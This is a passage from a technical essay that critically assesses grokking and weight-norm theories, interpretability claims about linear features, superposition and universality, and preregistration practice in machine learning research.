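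The March and May papers use different baselines for how fast AdamW should shrink the squared norm, so their figures, which seem contradictory, can't be compared directly. The March paper reports a rate of 1.41 times ηλ per step, and the May paper reports 0.24 times 2ηλ. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so it reduces the squared norm by about 2ηλ per step. With ηλ = 0.001, the measured rates are about 0.0014 and 0.0005 per step.

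Unlike the May fit, the March fit also allowed the norm to level off at a floor. When the group refitted comparable May runs with a floor, the rate was about 0.0011, which removes most of the disagreement. Differences in batch size and training data could account for the rest. Relative to the May baseline, the norms of the March networks shrank more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, although the group had described AdamW as speeding up the process.

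The May paper also added a second necessary condition, on the direction of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor makes a network more or less confident but hardly changes which answer it ranks first. Shrinking the weights therefore can't correct wrong answers unless their direction also changes. This is a good reason to add a condition, because it follows from how networks work and applies to untried cases. Truong and colleagues measured the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, and set the threshold at the angle where test accuracy passed 50 per cent. For p = 97 this was about 47 degrees.

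They report that all 36 runs in a follow-up study crossed the threshold before they grokked. The threshold is the angle for 50 per cent accuracy, and grokking meant reaching 99 per cent, so a network whose weights keep turning is almost bound to cross the threshold first. Their formula for how the threshold should depend on V_mem provided a better test. With its one constant fitted at p = 53, the formula gave 43.5 degrees for p = 113, and the measured angle was 44.3. The constant varied by only about 2 per cent across five values of p, which would be surprising if the condition had no empirical content.

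The proof of the direction condition is less convincing. Wrong answers have to change by about 800 in units of the logits, and the proof subtracts twice the error of a straight-line approximation from that amount. The worst-case estimate of the error is 1,450, so the proof guarantees no angle. The paper gets an angle of 47 degrees by ignoring the error, which it reports as about 2 per cent of the 800 in practice.

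### The first attempt to freeze the norm

The group then intervened at the moment of memorisation, using three seeds for each change and a limit of 30,000 steps.

| Change at memorisation | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| Multiply all weights by 0.9, once | 3 of 3 |
| Hold the norm at its current value | 0 of 3 |
| Switch off weight decay | 0 of 3 |

Truong and colleagues combine the last two rows as 0 of 6 against 3 of 3 and conclude that a shrinking norm is causally necessary. But only three of the six runs had a frozen norm. In the other three, the weights kept growing. Prieto and colleagues' account also predicts failure in those runs, because nothing limited the logits.

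The single rescaling is a problem for the May delay law. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 lowers the squared norm by 19 per cent, so according to the formula, grokking should have come about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. Three seeds are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not favour a law based on the norm alone.

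They explain the shortcut's failure with the direction condition, since the rescaled networks' weights still had to change direction. That explanation would work if changing direction were slower than shrinking the weights. They say in one passage that it is slower, but in another they say that shrinking is slower and sets the delay. Until they choose between these claims, the theory can explain the result whether a shortcut works or fails.

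### June 2026: later, but not never

In June, Truong and colleagues reported a much better intervention. They first trained a small network without attention layers on modular addition with p = 59, without fixing its norm. It reached 90 per cent test accuracy when its norm was close to 54.6, and that norm changed by only 1 to 2 per cent when they varied the amount of training data. They then trained new networks and, from some point after memorisation, multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of the usual value. They call this a clamp. They later did the same with a one-layer attention network.

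| Norm held at | Steps to grok, p = 59 | Steps to grok, attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × usual | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × usual | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Every seed in the table grokked at the norm where the clamp held it. The median time followed an exponential law:

steps to grok = constant × e^(αρ)

In the first network α was about 7.5, so each 15 per cent added to the norm roughly tripled the wait. In the attention network α was about 15, and the same increase multiplied the wait by ten.

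At ρ = 1.30 no seed grokked before step 20,000, and in an earlier report the group had concluded from this that a high norm prevents grokking. With a limit of 160,000 steps, every seed grokked. This is a clear case of a faulty auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that 20,000 steps were enough.

The experiment also tests the rival explanation from Lyle and colleagues that the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, is what matters. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30, which makes the weights about 1.5 times larger, lengthened the delay 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened it by only a factor of about two. If the relative size of the updates were the cause, the second change should have had the larger effect.

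These results contradict the May conclusion that the norm has to keep shrinking, at least in these networks, and they rule out a single critical norm. Truong and colleagues nevertheless describe them as confirming that the norm is the operative variable. They also suggest that the frozen runs in May would have grokked with more time. That extrapolates well beyond the June data, because the May runs held the norm at about 109, or 2.3 times its usual value when grokking began, and the June clamp never went above 1.3 times that value. If the June law applied, the frozen networks would have needed about 40 million steps. At the speed of the May runs, that would take several days on one graphics card, so it is feasible to test.

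There was already one exception in June. With p = 31 and the norm held at 0.85 times its usual value, the network memorised but did not grok in the time allowed. The group left this modulus out of the fit and suggested that a network needs some minimum norm to grok. That is plausible, but they give no way to calculate the minimum before a run, so for now we can tell that a norm was too low only after a network has failed to grok.

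### Where the norm is supposed to matter

The June scope condition is that the norm controls the timing of grokking where it sets the scale of the network's outputs. This condition makes sense because many transformers contain LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a step has almost no effect on anything after it, so their norm can drift without changing the outputs. Anyone can check the condition before a run by doubling the weights and measuring how much the outputs grow, though the group set no threshold for how much growth is enough.

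They tested the condition by removing LayerNorm from the attention network. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent, and clamping any one group of weights changed the timing by at most a factor of about two. Without it, the network followed the exponential law. This is good evidence, but the two tests used different clamps, since they report clamping one group at a time with LayerNorm and the whole network without it. The May experiment is evidence against the condition. According to its description, that network had LayerNorm, and freezing its total norm prevented grokking for 30,000 steps, while the controls grokked in 2,000 to 4,000. Applying the same clamp to the same network with and without LayerNorm would show whether the condition is right.

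Truong and colleagues write that the norm's control fades "exactly where these works operate", but they inferred this without rerunning any of their critics' experiments. Their explanation best fits a study by Verma, who limited the norm of a transformer with LayerNorm and saw no effect. The scope condition doesn't exclude Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network, which had no normalisation, so its weights did set the size of its outputs. That network isn't a counterexample to the June law, though, because the law no longer requires the norm to fall. Clamping the norm in that network would test the law.

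Sparse parity is harder to explain. The group saw no delay in 15 runs in March and three more in May, but reported in June that sparse parity does produce grokking. These results conflict only if the set-ups match, which isn't yet clear. The March runs used three relevant bits out of 20, 30 or 40, and the May runs used three out of 20 with 2,048 training examples. The June paper doesn't give the number of bits. The amount of training data also matters, since it changed the norm at which networks grokked. Still, the June result shows that the lack of a delay in March was not a property of sparse parity in general.

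The June parity network had no normalisation, and Truong and colleagues say that its total norm was the functionally relevant one. By their own condition, the modular-addition results should have held for parity too, but only some did. In modular addition, the clamp held networks in a slow, high-norm state that no setting of weight decay could reach, whereas on parity, weak weight decay had the same effect as the clamp. They hypothesise that parity has general solutions at many different norms, while modular addition has them at nearly a single norm. This hypothesis is a second scope condition, and nobody has tested it.

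### From the norm to the logits

Later in June, Truong (2026) pointed out in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* that the clamp had changed the logits as well as the norm, because larger weights produce larger logits. To separate the two, Truong held the norm at 1.15 times its usual value and divided the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before calculating the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the logits without changing the norm.

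With p = 59, networks at the usual norm grokked at step 3,675 and networks at the higher norm at step 12,600. Dividing the higher-norm networks' logits by 1.5 brought them back to almost their usual size, and grokking came at step 4,700. Dividing by 1.7 moved it to step 3,450, sooner than in the networks with the usual norm. Truong estimated from these runs that restoring the logits to exactly their usual size removes 83 per cent of the extra delay, and 89 per cent with p = 97. Each figure is based on 12 seeds. The time to memorise barely changed, so dividing the logits didn't simply speed up all of training.

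This change does more for the theory than any earlier one. It explains the scope condition, because if the logits are what matters, the norm should matter only where it affects them. It also led to a new prediction that could easily have failed. But in making the change, the group concedes a good deal to the critics who said the norm was not the operative variable, and moves close to the view of Prieto and colleagues.

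This explanation also needs its own condition, because all these results are for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With squared error, the training targets fix the size of the outputs, and changing the temperature hardly affected how long grokking took. Raising the norm still made it take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, and Truong doesn't claim to know why.

The same work weakens the claim that a high norm only ever delays grokking. Truong repeated two of the clamped runs in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes much smaller rounding errors. At 1.15 times the usual norm, the result was about the same. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks grokked at around step 25,000, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000, although extending the exponential law from the 64-bit result at 1.15 would put grokking at about step 26,000. The 32-bit success at 1.25 therefore seems to have depended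 on rounding errors bringing grokking forward, whereas in Prieto and colleagues' account rounding errors stop the network from learning.

Truong now fits the law only up to 1.15. The slower growth the group had seen at 1.30 might also come from rounding, since those runs are at an even higher norm. It is an open question whether an accurately computed network would ever grok there.

### Independent replication

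All four papers have the same lead author, and their main results come from small networks doing modular arithmetic. The outside studies they cite support parts of the explanation. Boursier and colleagues proved that idealised training with weight decay first fits a network to its data and then reduces the network's norm while keeping the fit. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms. However, they trained each network with only one seed, and the norms had a spread of about 15 per cent, much wider than the Hanoi group's 1 to 2 per cent. Yıldırım made grokking happen more than 20 times sooner by building a network whose internal magnitudes could not grow. Limiting those magnitudes also limits the logits, so this result fits the late June account at least as well as the March one.

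None of these studies repeats the clamp in a network without normalisation, so the exponential law rests on one group's experiments. The group has released its code, and most of its runs take only minutes. A useful replication would use 64-bit arithmetic throughout, vary the norm and the temperature separately, and include squared error, where the norm has an unexplained effect.

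## Interpretability claims about what training produces

Interpretability researchers, who examine the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their answers, discovered that a grokked network adds numbers as positions on circles. Their research relies on general claims about what training produces. The linear representation hypothesis is that training leads networks to represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks can hold more concepts than they have neurons by letting those directions overlap. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on the same task end up with the same features and algorithms.

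Some results seem to contradict each of the three claims. Defenders have sometimes responded by changing what a word such as "direction" or "algorithm" covers, instead of limiting the conditions under which the claim applies. Redefining a word can protect a claim just as well, and it is harder to notice.

### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. One can picture a list of 4,000 numbers as an arrow in a space with 4,000 dimensions. On the linear view, every concept, or feature, has an arrow of its own, and the activations a are a sum of these arrows:

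a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here f₁ is the arrow for the first feature and c₁ is how strongly that feature is present.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an article in the AI company Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote that features are "represented as directions in activation space" and noted that this is not a trivial claim. A neutral reader would have taken it to rule out a feature that needs more than one direction. It also seemed to rule out a direction that represents one thing at small magnitudes and something unrelated at large ones.

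In May 2024 Engels and colleagues reported features of the first kind. In several language models, the days of the week lay on a circle, and so did the months. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a model can compute which day comes two days after Saturday by turning about 103 degrees. A single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of a line, although they are neighbours. When Engels and colleagues altered the activations within the plane of the circle, the models' answers to such questions changed, which suggests that the models were using the circle.

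Two months later Chris Olah, with Adam Jermyn as editor, restated the hypothesis in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The restatement mainly claims that features combine by addition and that the length of a feature's arrow shows how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is only probably about Monday, the Monday arrow should be shorter. Olah and Jermyn did not insist that features are one-dimensional. They wrote that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some aren't, but that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations are not linear in the restated sense.

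Judging by the dated texts, the restatement widened the claim, since the 2022 wording described features as directions and gave readers no reason to expect a circle. But the change was hardly invented to accommodate Engels and colleagues' result, because Olah and Josh Batson had published a toy model of curved, multi-dimensional features a year earlier, in May 2023. The restatement also openly dropped one prohibition, kept the other, and specified what kind of result would refute the claim.

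Without some limit on what counts as a multi-dimensional feature, a defender of the theory could call the whole list of 4,000 activations a single feature with 4,000 dimensions, and no observation could conflict with that. Olah and Jermyn thought that multi-dimensional features might need a further property but were not confident how to formalise it. Engels and colleagues proposed counting a feature as multi-dimensional only if it cannot be split into simpler features that are independent or never occur together.

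### A code that uses length instead of direction

The next month, Csordás and colleagues (2024) reported a result of the kind that the restated hypothesis rules out. They trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The networks had to store the order of the tokens, and they marked each token's position by the magnitude of its stored vector, not by the vector's direction.

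Decimal numbers work similarly. The number 7.35 stores the digits 7, 3 and 5 at three different scales. Reading the second digit requires removing the first, which no weighted sum can do. Csordás and colleagues called these codes "onion" representations because the larger layers have to be peeled off to reach the smaller ones.

The smallest networks learned only the onion code, while larger ones also had linear representations. An obvious response is to limit the hypothesis to networks above a certain size. Simon expects any realistic theory of deep learning to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", which is sensible but doesn't identify any of them in advance. The size condition is also still vague, and only one good example supports it. A researcher could make it more precise for the repetition task by finding the size at which linear codes appear, then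 predicting where they will appear for longer sequences or larger vocabularies.

### Steering vectors that don't add up

The onion networks are very different from the language models that most interpretability researchers study. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) looked for counterexamples in ordinary language models using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. At one length, for example, it made responses negative in tone. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third.

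If these vectors count as features, both parts of the 2024 restatement are false in general. Hewitt expected defenders to reply that the vectors don't count, because gradient descent had searched for vectors with exactly these effects and the ones it found aren't natural. Hewitt answered that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two sets of average activations, are odd objects too. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples.

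That is a fair demand, since "natural" could easily come to mean "behaves linearly". A vector could instead be defined as natural if ordinary text produces activations containing it at the length in question. A researcher could check this before steering anything. If Hewitt's vectors fail the check, they show how a model responds to activations that did not occur in training, but not how it represents concepts in normal use. But if the defender replies this way, people who steer models could no longer rely on the hypothesis to predict the results, because steering works by pushing activations to values that ordinary text may not produce.

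Defenders can also retreat to a weaker claim. Hewitt cites Smith's distinction between a strong version, which says that all features are linear, and a weak version, which says that some are. Hewitt accepts that the experiments do not refute the weak version. No number of non-linear features could refute it, so it gives a researcher no reason to expect the next feature to be linear.

### What superposition predicted

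A space with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, and that the extent to which they do this depends on how rarely the features occur.

Their toy model had to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of activations and then reconstruct it:

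reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the vector that represents one feature, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. The model had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spaced like the points of a regular pentagon.

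The reason is interference. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31 in each of its neighbours. The offsets and the ReLU can remove a signal that small. But if a feature's two neighbours are both present, it gets a false signal of 0.62. Suppose the features occur independently. If each is present half the time, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the other four is present with a given feature. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, the chance is about 4 per cent, so overlapping causes very little error.

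In the toy model, the hypothesis clearly ruled out heavy overlap between features that often occur together. It is much harder to say what it rules out in a language model, because nobody has an agreed list of the model's features or knows how often each occurs. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Other researchers filled this gap with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Inferring superposition from such neurons, as many people did, requires an auxiliary hypothesis. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as linearly representing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as directions at right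 angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, although there is no superposition.

### The case for clean neurons

Partly because of polysemantic neurons, much of the field switched from studying neurons directly to using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a long learned list. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the switch had been unnecessary.

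In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata withdrew evidence that he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and this became the first published example of superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata also thinks the cat-and-car neuron was simply responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

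Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the data and model size the same but added architectural improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features in single neurons when they run short of capacity, the small versions should have had more of these mixed neurons. Instead their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This test is useful because the two accounts predict different results, but it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which things are related.

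In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards all changed between the two studies, so the difference doesn't show how wrong the earlier figure was.

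That dependence is a weakness in the argument. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job branches out as it grows. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He worked on a 2021 paper that included the idea, before the dispute began. But a few plausible steps can connect almost any two topics, so someone could use the idea to explain away any mixture. A judge should ask how often people can find an equally good chain between topics taken at random from different neurons. It also helps to watch neurons during training, as Cammarata has done, because a branch ought to grow from something the neuron already detected.

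Other studies rely less on one person's judgement. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. A companion to the essay by Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire began by listing results that would have counted against it, such as finding that no description of a neuron was precise enough to predict when it fires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in one language model's expert layers, which raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

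Random text is an easy comparison, because most passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. Simulating the activations token by token is a harder test. In the range of strong activations, simulations from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, and they make their strongest claims only about activations in roughly the top or bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range. This limit is a proper scope condition, because anyone can check an activation's strength before looking at what it means.

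### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which inputs make it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

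One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B, adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. The figure of 1 per cent measures outputs, so it doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

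This is a redefinition, but a fairly harmless one. Shone and Dunlap say plainly what they changed, and the new definition has its own consequences, which they could test by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found, for example, that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to that fact. Still, quoting the 1 per cent as an answer to the question people were asking in 2020 would be a mistake.

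### Replies and a proposed reconciliation

According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because someone can know the main job of every part in an engine without knowing how the engine works.

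The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

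Goodfire tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Goodfire kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen groups and left untouched another group that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that group too, the share kept was about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the tokens had been sorted.

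These results limit the claim that a few neurons account for most of the computation, which looks weaker in dense models. They don't show that the neurons mix unrelated concepts, and inneratom-ai says that a test of the 90 per cent figure is still to come. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the findings hold for, and suggests testing gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. If descriptions worked only on ordinary prose, they would fail where people most need to explain a model's behaviour.

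Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a condition that would let both sides be right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons themselves. The need for compression is greater in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream that is 4,096 numbers wide.

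Linsefors came to this view after Cammarata's essay appeared, but there are reasons for it. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A method for splitting a network's weights into components also yielded fewer active components than there are neurons. People can check whether a vector belongs to the residual stream before they look at any results, so that part of the condition is sound.

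Linsefors limits the claim about superposition to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with room to spare has no need to compress. The capacity condition is risky because if someone finds no superposition in a residual stream, a defender can say that the network wasn't full. To support that reply, the defender would have to estimate capacity separately, perhaps by measuring how much performance drops when the residual stream is made narrower.

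### Two ways to add on a circle

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim called universality. In its strongest form, universality means that networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. If this were true, analyzing one of these networks would be enough to understand them all.

Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition adds the two numbers' angles on a circle by multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock, and found that other networks trained on the same problem used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

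A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two positions. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. All three sums leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 12, so the network only has to recognise which line the midpoint is on. But the midpoint of opposite positions, such as 12 and 6, is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't identify the remainder.

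The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c show the difference. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, multiplied by a whole number that differs from circle to circle:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza methods both give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. Researchers can tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depends on the distance between a and b.

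Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned. Networks with equal attention to both numbers tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. A defender of universality could then have added the scope condition that networks with the same kind of attention learn the same algorithm.

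### Rescue by a more abstract description

McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and other solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that only one whole number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, namely 8. Each remainder narrows the possibilities. On this account, each circle in the network similarly gives partial information about the answer.

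This kind of reply adds no exceptions, so the claim still applies to every network and looks as strong as before. But it has less empirical content, because networks that used to count as different now count as the same. How much less depends on how abstract the description is.

| What all networks are said to do | Does it cover both Clock and Pizza? | A correct network that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
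| Add angles by multiplying coordinates | No | One that uses midpoints |
| Combine partial information from several circles | Yes | One that stores a separate answer for every pair |
| Return the remainder of the sum | Yes | None |

At the level of the last row, universality is true of every network that solves the task, however it does so. A judge can therefore ask a defender to describe a network that would get the right answers and still break the rule. McCracken and colleagues can do this. Their theory also implied that the number of features needed by a network with trainable embeddings or several hidden layers should grow only with the logarithm of n, the number that the sum is divided by, so squaring n would only double the number of features. They report that experiments confirmed this. The redescription was progressive by Lakatos's standard, since it led to a new prediction that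 succeeded.

A later study by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues denied that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms at all. The researchers treated all the neurons in one circle as a single object, compared the shapes of these objects across hundreds of circuits, and found them equivalent. This is better evidence than a comparison of two hand-picked networks. But Zhong and colleagues could still point to the factor that separates the two scores. Whether that factor makes the algorithms "different" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who plans to edit one network using a map of another needs the details to match, and networks that fit the same abstract description may still differ in their details.

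Wu and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much a shared description explains. They studied networks trained on another mathematical operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, for which two earlier research teams had proposed different algorithms. They used their own description to prove a minimum accuracy for each network they had trained. For 45 per cent of the networks, this minimum was at least 95 per cent. An empty description could not guarantee any accuracy, so the method guards against excessive abstraction. It also shows how many networks the description leaves unexplained.

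### One model and one seed

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm because they trained many networks. Most studies of circuits examine only one model, often at a single point in its training. Biderman and colleagues point out that when researchers find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or would appear with another random seed. They cite one study that compared model sizes and stages of training, in which the high-level mechanisms were consistent, though the parts that carried them out sometimes differed.

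A finding from one network could hold for most networks or only a few, and one network isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks with different seeds and finds the same algorithm in all of them. At the 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 26 per cent of seeds could still produce a different one. Getting that figure below 5 per cent takes 59 networks with no exceptions. A claim about what training produces also needs a comparison with untrained networks, since some of the structure may come from the data or the design.

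The tools for finding features also depend on random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. On one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only about 30 per cent of their features in common. This disagreement came entirely from the autoencoders. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results.

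Features that only one autoencoder finds may still be real. If the model has far more features than an autoencoder can list, two autoencoders may each have found different real ones. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same activations, none of them special to the model. Either way, one autoencoder's list is not a complete inventory of what training produced, so a theory that predicts particular features should be tested with several autoencoders.

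Studying neurons avoids this difficulty, because the neurons are part of the network and two researchers will always find the same ones. But the results may still depend on the seed used to train the network. Researchers can check this in small networks by retraining them dozens of times, but laboratories rarely train a large language model twice with only the seed changed. Researchers can compare different large models, as inneratom-ai did for sparsity, but those models also differ in their data and design, so it is hard to tell whether the seed, the data or the design caused a difference.

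## Stating the scope before the run

A laboratory that can afford to train a large model only once can't repeat the run to test how general its results are, but it can write down beforehand what it expects and under which conditions. Preregistration means recording a prediction and its method of analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the result. If the record also states the conditions under which the theory should hold, nobody has to work out its original scope after a failure, as people had to do with the information bottleneck theory.

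In a registered report, researchers submit their plan to a journal or conference before they have any results. If reviewers approve it, the editors agree to publish the paper however the experiment turns out. Reviewers can therefore object to a condition such as "large enough" while the researchers still have time to replace it with a number.

### What a record can and cannot show

A dated record can show that a condition wasn't added after the result, but not that the condition is true. In Many Labs 5, for example, experts put their conditions on record in advance, and meeting them made almost no difference to the results.

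Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe the main benefit as letting readers see which parts of an analysis the researchers planned and which they decided on later. Pre-registration discourages people from adapting their choices to the data but doesn't prevent it. Services such as OSF and AsPredicted time-stamp each plan but let its author decide when to make it public. Unless the record is public from the start, someone could register 20 conditions and publish only the one that worked, which would be no better than searching old runs for a setting that fits.

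Researchers can publish a forecast before a run without a special journal. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, posts its forecasts on the code-sharing site GitHub. To prove that nobody has edited a forecast file since it was posted, a researcher can also publish its content hash, a short code that changes if the file does.

### Trials in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held a workshop in 2020 to try out something close to registered reports. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that authors submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design. The authors were to run the experiments after acceptance. The organisers thought the field rewarded researchers too heavily for beating the best published score, so negative results went unpublished and other groups wasted effort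 repeating them.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers. Judging by their titles, most propose or compare methods for tasks such as object detection and video generation, and few test a general claim about learning. One exception tests the "genomic bottleneck hypothesis". In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues call the 2020 workshop a successful pilot and report several requests to repeat it. A second workshop followed in 2021, with talks on three of the 23 papers and a panel on the first authors' experience.

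The workshops show that some researchers in the field are willing to work this way. Finding out whether it makes their conclusions more reliable would require comparing registered studies with similar unregistered ones.

Hofman and colleagues wrote about predictive modelling, in which researchers build a model to forecast an outcome and test it on data they have held back. One of their examples is predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100 per cent accurate, because few posts get that many. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tries both can report only the first and present it as a success.

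They therefore proposed that researchers make two records. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome, how they will divide and filter the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare. They make the second record after choosing a model but before using the test data. Between the two, they can try as many models as they like.

Machine-learning researchers used the template in a practice exercise, and interviews suggested that several might have overestimated their models' performance without it. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it depends on judging what people would have done otherwise.

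The same two stages would suit a theory of training. A theorist could record the general claim, explore freely to find where it holds, and then record the scope condition before starting new runs to test it.

### The Delphi forecast

Scaling laws are well suited to preregistration because they predict a number. Marin built a suite of models called Delphi to test such predictions. For the main forecast, Will Held and the Marin Community fitted a law to small runs and preregistered the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, as they describe in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the result and used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models.

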